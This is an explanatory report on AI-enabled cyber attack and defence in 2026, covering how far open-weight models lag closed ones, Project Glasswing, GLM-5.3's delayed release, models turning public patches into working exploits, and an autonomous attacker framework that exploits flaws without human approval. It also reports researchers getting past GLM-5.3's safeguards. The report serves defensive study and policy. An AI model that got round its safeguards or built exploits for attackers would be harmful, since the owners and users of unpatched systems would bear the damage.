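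## How long restricted access keeps a capability from attackers

An attacker who loses access to one company's model can switch once an equally capable model is available without the same controls. In cybersecurity, the wait has recently been about four to seven months, so the second premise, that capabilities spread within months, fairly describes 2026. But the wait depends on the task, and it can grow when the best closed models suddenly improve.

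### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper to reach

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two goals a government may have when it restricts AI. With what she calls a frontier target, the government wants to keep track of the most advanced systems at any given time. With a fixed-capability target, it wants to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, out of the wrong hands.

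A capability is easier to restrict while only frontier models have it. Training the best models takes more computing power every year, so only a few companies can do it, in data centres that are hard to hide. But once one developer has reached a given level of performance, matching it gets much cheaper. Chips do more calculations per dollar, better training methods need fewer calculations, and later developers can skip the first one's failed experiments.

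The reported fall in the cost of matching GPT-3, to a tenth in two years, gives a sense of the speed. Suppose a model that writes working exploits costs $100 million to train today, and the cost of matching it falls at the same rate. After *t* years it will be

*C(t)* = $100 million × 10^(−*t*/2)

or about $32 million after one year, $10 million after two and $1 million after four. A law that covered training runs above $50 million would catch the first developer and miss anyone who repeated the work a year later. The government could lower the threshold to $5 million, but it would then have to watch many more companies and universities, and by the third year that law would miss people too.

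Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that long-term restrictions on AI misuse would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

Toner's alternative is to make good use of the adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when defenders can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, or when somebody first demonstrates it, and ends when the capability is widely available. Companies can make it end later by keeping their strongest models private for a while, and researchers can make it start earlier by improving their forecasts of what models will soon be able to do. Toner would use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive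 tools with the best models and plan for recovery from major attacks.

A good forecast might persuade a hospital to test its backups a year earlier, but it would not help the volunteers behind Quayside, the hypothetical web server, fix a mistake that nobody had found. They need a tool that can find the mistake, and they need it before attackers have one.

### The case for lasting restrictions

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed a nonproliferation strategy in 2025. They want to keep AI that could do catastrophic damage away from malicious actors indefinitely. Their strategy has three parts:

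- Compute security means tracking where advanced chips are, to restrict their spread.
- Information security means locking down the weights of dangerous models so that nobody can steal them.
- AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help an attacker.

The main reason for such a strategy is that if a single attack could kill thousands of people, a society cannot safely wait to learn from the first one. Toner accepts this, and also accepts that some groups would try such attacks and that nobody can yet reliably stop them. She disagrees about whether restrictions could last, and about what they would do to people's freedom if governments seriously tried to make them last.

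The three parts also depend on cooperation from every developer that can train a dangerous model. Protection against theft doesn't help when a company chooses to publish its weights, and whoever downloads them can often remove the safeguards. Chip controls could still slow such a company. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked the most advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier. Toner thinks chip controls could limit who builds the largest data centres. She considers them useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement, and eight chips may be enough for an old capability.

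In practice, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, mainly want to hold back open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt.

### Measuring the lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with the closed models that performed about as well, then counts the months between their release dates.

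One set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would normally need someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, in February.

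AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI treats this as the weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

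For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The gap had therefore narrowed.

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity index Barry used, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

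Epoch AI appears to have reached its higher figure by counting back from October, whereas AISI counted back from the open model's release. The higher figure therefore does not show that the gap widened again after July. Counting back from mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, would give roughly four to five months. AISI's method estimates how long open-weight developers take to catch up. Epoch AI's method gives the age of the best ability that anyone can download today, and that age rises every day until the next open release.

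The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability, while AISI put it five months behind on the short cyber tasks. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half. AISI, however, probably overstates it slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of Epoch AI's scores rest on only a few tests.

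Averages also hide what happens after a sudden advance. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever seen. Three months later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, was still well behind. One test asked models to write exploits for 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, ran their own commands in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

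On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An open-weight model can therefore be useful for attacking a small, badly defended network while it is still months behind the frontier at writing exploits.

The lag for general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. That figure does not carry over directly to cybersecurity, but defenders who plan for a four-month lag lose very little if it turns out to be seven.

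### What an attempt costs

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Somebody with $85 could make one attempt with Opus 4.5 or 71 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek got less far than an older and weaker Claude model.

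AISI made a fairer comparison on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Selecting tasks this way leaves mostly easier ones, but a criminal who needs only an easy task done can use the cheaper model to attack many more targets for the same money.

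Most people who download GLM-5.3 would have to rent machines to run it, because its 753 billion parameters take up roughly 750 gigabytes of memory even in a compact format. This hardware barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year.

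### Project Glasswing as a use of the buffer

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start on attackers by limiting access to Mythos Preview to a selected group of them, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It had concluded that the model was the first that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and that other companies would eventually have similar models.

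The launch partners in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits matter because the model's list price is $125 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, about 28 times what Z.ai charges for GLM-5.3.

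Eight weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were joining. The first group had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and the second included organisations from all five sectors. New members have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access, which is sensible because an attacker who broke into a member's systems might be able to use the model.

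Anthropic chose members by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many supply software to other organisations, so one repair can protect many customers once they install it. Members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, though each flaw also has to be repaired and the repair installed.

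Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Less than four months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that such models had "now arrived". This slightly overstates the case, because GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index and is only one model, while the prediction was about many companies, but attackers need only one. The first Glasswing members had about five months' head start before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and the second group had about three.

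Most defenders had no head start. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations. A small hospital outside the programme can still receive a repaired web server from a supplier inside it, but the programme doesn't help the hospital with software that only it uses or with a password shared among its staff.

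### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls, while selected security partners tried the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that this appeared to be the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

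Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model also got better at exploiting them. Its documentation, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". On the test that Kimi K3 had struggled with, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The two best closed models in Z.ai's comparison scored 78.0% and 76.5%.

All of this improvement came from further training the model underlying GLM-5.2, which was already public. Toner had worried that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Few criminals could afford to repeat Z.ai's work, but a well-funded state might manage it without waiting for GLM-5.3, which would make withholding the newer weights less effective.

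The two-week delay was also short compared with the work defenders had to do. Quayside's volunteers needed 47 days to turn a private report into a patch. If a partner had used GLM-5.3 to find that flaw on the first day of the delay, the weights would have come out with more than a month of work remaining. Measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, the delay lengthened the buffer by about a ninth.

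By early September, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people would then modify or use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary restriction on access with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of earlier open-weight models.

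The model is still some way from being able to carry out attacks reliably on its own. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

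There was little public sign of harm at first. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that releasing the weights of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, since not much had changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it" and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly period of repair. A month without visible harm was weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and some victims take months to notice a break-in.

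His comparison also leaves out what defenders did between April and September. If Mythos's weights had come out in April, attackers would have had them before Glasswing's members had repaired anything.

### What fits into six months

Suppose, using invented dates, that a company gives a restricted model to selected defenders on day 0 and an open-weight model matches it on day 180. On day 30, the defenders find one serious flaw in each of three products: a web browser, a program on companies' servers, and a controller for factory pumps and valves.

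| Product | Fix ready | Most copies updated | Compared with day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Day 45 | Day 60 | 120 days early |
| Company servers | Day 90 | Day 165 | 15 days early |
| Industrial controller | Day 180 | Day 480 | 300 days late |

The browser downloads its own updates and needs only a restart. The companies test the new version first and install it on a night when few people are working. The factories have to wait for a planned shutdown, because a controller that fails to restart could stop production or hurt someone.

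If the buffer shrinks to 120 days, the browser is still updated two months early, and the controller is late either way. The servers go from 15 days early to 45 days late. A modest change in the lag therefore matters most for systems that take a few months to update.

Late access can do as much damage as a short buffer. Suppose the server program's makers join eight weeks after the start, as Glasswing's second group did, while every other step takes as long as before and the open-weight model arrives on the same day. Most servers are then up to date only on day 221, 41 days after the open-weight model arrives. Letting those makers in at the start would help them as much as delaying the open-weight model by another eight weeks.

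No plausible delay saves the controller, so its owners would do better to disconnect it from the internet in the meantime.

### Whether strong defenders make a short delay worthwhile

A short delay may still be very valuable, because the defenders best placed to use it often maintain software that others depend on. If a browser's maker fixes a hundred flaws before attackers can find them, a school with no technician is safer once its browsers update, even if it has no access to the restricted model and doesn't know the model exists.

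This argument is good when it concerns flaws in software that one capable maker can update everywhere, but weaker for everything the school has to do itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar disagreement about open-weight models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, calls that overstated, and the article points out that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Delangue's point applies much better to the browser than to the hospital's own network.

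A delay also protects only against attacks that need the newest models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man with little evident skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both already outdated when the case came to light. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine. For routine break-ins like these, the delay has already ended. Axios reported in June that researchers can find even some of the flaws that Mythos finds without using it.

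Uren reads the Five Eyes agencies' call to action that month as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. He calls the attempt "an unwinnable battle", and over several years he is probably right. But the agencies were urging organisations to prepare, which makes sense however long restrictions last. Restrictions also did keep Mythos-level exploit writing out of general circulation for most of the spring and summer of 2026.

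Restricted access also keeps the capability from some defenders. A small software firm outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to check its code, and when GLM-5.3 came out, the firm and its attackers got a comparable tool at the same time. The firm would then have to fix all its flaws, because an attacker would need only one that was still open. Firms like this have the most to gain from joining a restricted programme early, particularly if they supply hospitals and schools that cannot check the software themselves.

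## The race between installing a fix and exploiting the flaw

Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to build an exploit while other people are still installing it. Building one used to take weeks of skilled work. AI models have now done it within hours in tests, and some real attacks have begun less than a day after a flaw became public. Organisations often take weeks to patch. The third premise in the case for downstream defence is that attackers now move faster than defenders install fixes. This is well supported for the flaws attackers exploit, but they ignore most flaws. Rushed updates can also cause damage.

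### How a fix reveals the flaw

The patch for Quayside, the hypothetical web server, might add one line that checks the length of an uploaded file's name. An attacker who compares the patched version with the old one can infer that the old one accepted names that were too long. Security specialists call this patch diffing. It is easiest with open-source software, whose code anyone can read, but specialists can also compare programs published only in compiled form (as instructions for a computer), such as Windows.

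The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation. For most Windows flaws, it starts on the second Tuesday of the month, when Microsoft releases its regular updates. For Firefox, it starts before the update is released, because Mozilla, the browser's maker, first puts fixes into its public source code. Until the release, even the most careful user has nothing to install.

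Patch diffing was once slow enough to give defenders some time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that WannaCry, a self-spreading attack on Windows machines, struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in remote-access equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Of 25 n-days that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. Monthly updates and gradual rollouts made sense when attackers were this slow.

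In the Quayside story, the criminals finished their exploit eight days after the patch came out. If they had needed only one day, the hospital would have been no worse off, because it took 28 days to patch and lost its server anyway. But a law firm that patched on the fifth day would have gone from safe to exposed.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six of the company's models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. The models could see the changed code and run the versions from before and after each fix, but had no internet access or confidential bug reports. Their first task was to crash the old version but not the new one, which shows that a model has found the flaw that the patch fixed. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches, 13 of them within 40 minutes, while Opus 4.5 did it for two.

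The models then tried to turn the crashes into exploits that could run an attacker's own commands. Opus 4.8 built two, and Mythos Preview built eight in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla had published the fix for the flaw behind that first exploit 18 days before shipping it, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had a working exploit for more than two weeks before ordinary users could update.

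The Windows test was harder because the models were given only compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notices. It covered 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of them and built complete exploits for eight, while none of the other models completed one. The exploits gave a limited user account full control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

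Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of their machines. It does not force a restart until day 11.

These exploits would not have been enough for a real attack. The Firefox test ran the browser's engine on its own, so the models did not have to get past the barriers between a web page and the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine, perhaps through a stolen password. An attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues also switched off the models' safeguards and reported the fastest of three attempts for each patch.

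Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit for 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, so their conclusion that one person can now turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon is overstated. But an attacker often needs only one working exploit and can pick the easiest flaw.

They also chose Firefox partly because it favours defenders, since it downloads its own updates and the user only has to restart it. The typical fix in their sample reached users 19 days after it became public, which is quick compared with business software. If Firefox's updates were too slow, those for most other software probably are too.

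Newer models have done this work on a much larger scale. In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The model also built 948 working exploits that raise a user's privileges, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports.

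### Epoch AI's test with an open-weight model

In October, Epoch AI reported a fuller attack on Firefox, this time with the open-weight GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the goal as a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. Such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone signed in to a website.

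GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the researchers gave it only what was public on the release day, told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and let it work for up to 48 hours. Its fastest success took 12 hours. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Mozilla labels security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, without describing the flaws. The model identified the security fixes on its own, so the vague labels did not protect users.

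Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, not counting preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and building a realistic test environment, or more than $16,000 per version when averaged over six versions. The $1,000 figure is a better guide to what a group would pay to attack the next version once it had everything set up. A first attempt would cost more, though perhaps not as much as a research project.

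Against the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed a second flaw, as well as the one with a published fix, to get past the browser's other protections. The second flaw was a zero-day that nobody had made public, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Because the attacks needed both flaws, delivering the published fix sooner would still have stopped them.

Similar attacks on Chrome using GLM-5.3 failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on those too. Both browsers now get updates every week, so the release schedule alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Ament and colleagues warn that the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

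Ament and colleagues want fixes to reach users faster. If a fix becomes public a week before it ships, and attackers need two days to build an exploit, they have about five days to use it before anyone can install the fix. The authors suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping a fix private prevents this head start, but it doesn't protect users who take a month to update, because attackers can compare the old and new versions from release day to find the flaw.

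### What attackers do with automated frameworks

Attackers have built systems that do much the same work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report published in November, describes one that Google's researchers found on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system, which they named exploit_agent, uses several AI models to compare the code of popular web software before and after each patch, writes an exploit for the flaw the patch fixes, and runs it without human approval.

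The server also held stolen data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state. Two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

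The discovery shows that somebody has automated the whole sequence from patch to attack. It is weaker evidence of how well the system works because, as Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. Google's researchers think attackers may gain more from using models on n-days than from hunting for zero-days, since a patch leaves much less code to search.

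The speed of exploitation is easier to document in individual cases. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo, a programming tool, after nine hours and 41 minutes. These are striking examples rather than averages, and neither is evidence that attackers used AI.

In late August, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print management software before the public knew about them. Once the details came out, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a separate campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits began attacking hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that in one case the intruders went from initial access to administrator control of the network within minutes.

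Many AI-written exploits don't work, however. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most were useless and probably written by AI. Counting published exploits therefore exaggerates the danger, although defenders still have to work out which ones are real.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that by November it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving automated frameworks, at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. It stresses that the frameworks help attackers reach more organisations faster but do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target.

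Most of its advice is therefore familiar. Organisations should take systems off the internet where they can, patch the riskiest flaws first, use login methods that resist phishing, and give each account as few permissions as possible. If they can't patch a system quickly, they should consider disconnecting it or protecting it another way. The FBI followed a day later with Countershift, a six-step approach that also aims to get break-ins reported faster (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

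Automated attack frameworks that run without restraint leave many traces, which for now makes them easier for defenders to detect, but this is of little help to an organisation where nobody watches the logs.

### How much a faster exploit adds to exposure

Verizon's annual breach studies give a rough idea of how long patching takes. The 2024 edition found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that 8% were still unfixed after a year. The 2025 edition found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of such flaws in internet-facing equipment, like remote-access gateways, during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

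A simple model shows what happens when exploits arrive sooner. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every *h* days, and a working exploit appears *t* days after the patch. After *s* days, a share 2^(−*s*/*h*) of the machines is still unpatched. Adding up that share for every day from *t* onwards gives the average exposure, the number of days a machine spends unpatched while a working exploit exists:

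*E* = ∫ₜ^∞ 2^(−*s*/*h*) d*s* = (*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The results, in days per machine, are:

| Exploit appears | Half patched every 30 days | Half patched every 15 days | Half patched every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 21.6 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Day 14 | 31.3 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| Day 1 | 42.3 | 20.7 | 9.1 |

If owners patch half of their remaining unpatched machines every 30 days, an exploit that arrives on day 1 instead of day 30 roughly doubles the average exposure per machine, from 21.6 days to 42.3. Patching half every 15 days instead reduces exposure to 20.7 days, slightly below the original level.

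Organisations that patch quickly see the largest relative increase in exposure, though they are still much safer than those that patch slowly. If they patch half their machines every week, their exposure rises from half a day to about nine days, an 18-fold increase, because they can no longer finish most of their patching before the exploit arrives.

Once exploits arrive on day 1, attackers have little to gain from being faster, because an exploit on the day of release would add only about one day of exposure, even for the slowest group in the table. Defenders can still gain a great deal by patching faster. At the pace Verizon measured in 2024, with half the flaws fixed in 55 days, an exploit on day 1 would mean 78 days of exposure.

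But the model underestimates how many flaws stay open for a long time. If owners kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, only 1% would still be open after a year, whereas Verizon found 8%. The formula fails for machines that nobody ever patches, because their exposure never ends.

If 10% of machines are forgotten and never patched, average exposure over the first year is about 74 days, assuming an exploit on day 1 and the 30-day pace for the other machines. The forgotten machines account for nearly half of that exposure. Doubling the patching speed of the rest cuts the average by about a quarter, compared with half when every machine is eventually patched. An organisation in this position may gain more from finding its forgotten machines and switching them off than from speeding up its regular updates.

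The formula also assumes that the patch comes before the exploit. Otto reports that attackers used 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Faster patching cannot prevent zero-day attacks, because they begin before a patch exists.

### Choosing which flaws to fix first

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, by VulnCheck's count, so an organisation that treats every update as an emergency will spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody would have used. Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws, attackers will use 14 of them, and the staff can fix 100 this month. If the staff choose at random, they can expect to fix one or two of the 14. If a good ranking puts ten of the 14 among the first hundred, they will fix those ten with 100 repairs instead of the roughly 700 they would need by choosing at random.

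CISA has published the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue since 2021. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and owners can take a clear action, usually installing a patch. The directive that created the catalogue generally gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with recent flaws. CISA's November guide refers organisations to a newer directive, BOD 26-04, for help with ranking updates by risk.

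The catalogue is reliable because it records flaws that attackers have already exploited, which also means it cannot protect the first victims. If an attack starts ten hours after disclosure, an owner who waits for the flaw to appear in the catalogue may be too late.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes a daily score for each flaw. A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance. The score doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do, so a hospital might reasonably fix a 2% flaw in its patient records system before a 10% flaw in its canteen menu screen.

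Forecasts based on past attacks may become less accurate as exploits become easier to develop. Attackers have ignored many flaws partly because few people had the skill to exploit them. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14. It also gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change.

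The ratings are forecasts of what attackers will do, so a crash in a laboratory does not prove them wrong. Criminals who already have enough easy targets may never bother with a difficult flaw, even when a model could exploit it for $2,000. But difficulty is becoming a weaker reason to postpone a patch. It still makes sense to prioritise patches by whether strangers can reach the system over the internet and what they could do once inside.

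### When the update does the damage

Organisations have good reason to test updates before installing them, because a bad one can do great damage. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software watches computers for signs of intrusion, sent its customers a faulty update. Its new detection rules referred to a 21st piece of input, but the software supplied only 20. The mismatch crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand.

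The update contained detection rules rather than a patch for a vulnerability, but CrowdStrike sent such rules out quickly for a similar reason, to protect customers before attackers reached them. Its automated checks missed the error, and the file went to all customers at once. Customers who had chosen to run an older version of the main software received it too, because that setting didn't apply to detection rules. Afterwards CrowdStrike began releasing these updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

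A staged release need not take weeks. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines and waited an hour, the crashes would probably have been obvious after about 85,000 failures. In the exposure model, trying a patch on a few machines for one day adds at most a day of exposure to each of the others. That is a small addition to the 42 days of exposure in the slow case, and worth accepting to catch a bad update. The extra day matters much more for an organisation that already patches within a week, and it may be too long to wait when attackers are already using the flaw.

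A hospital could patch some systems sooner than others. It might test a patch for its internet-facing web server for an hour and install it the same evening, keeping a copy of the old version in case the new one fails. A patch for a scanner that only the radiology department's computers can reach could wait for the monthly restart, because an intruder would first have to get into the hospital's network and a faulty update could stop the hospital from scanning patients.

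## When flaws are found faster than they are fixed

The fourth premise in the case for downstream defence is that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, is the bottleneck. A hospital can install a patch only after somebody has written one. In the Quayside story, the volunteers took 47 days to release a fix for a single flaw, and a project like theirs can now receive dozens of AI-generated reports at once. The premise is largely true of software that volunteers maintain, although checking a report often takes them longer than writing the patch. Companies with paid security staff have fixed far more flaws. But fixes make software safer only if attackers then struggle to find other flaws.

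### What happened to 37,966 suspected flaws

Anthropic has used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. It posts the counts on a public dashboard, which it updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder published the equivalent counts for 22 May, a few weeks after Project Glasswing began.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
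| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model has produced and nobody has yet checked. Anthropic passes some candidates to six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. By November the firms had reviewed about one candidate in six and confirmed 94% of those. The confirmed flaws include some already reported and some the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

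Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it and its partners lack the capacity to report. It calls human review the rate-limiting step in disclosure, so the first backlog forms before maintainers know about the flaws.

Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked reports. The findings may include false alarms. The reports had gone to 281 projects by May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*) and to 680 by November.

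In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic sent 3,491 more reports, about 21 a day, and maintainers fixed 532 more flaws, about three a day. The number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed nearly four years to clear the backlog.

The share of reports that maintainers had fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the share they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. Some maintainers may fix flaws without replying, but the drop suggests that many have fallen behind even in answering reports.

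### How far the backlog can mislead

Many of the reports were too recent for anyone to expect a fix. If Anthropic sent them at a steady pace, about 3,170 were at least 90 days old on 2 November. Even if all 629 fixes were for those older reports, maintainers had resolved only about a fifth of them. Recent reports explain part of the backlog, but probably not most of it.

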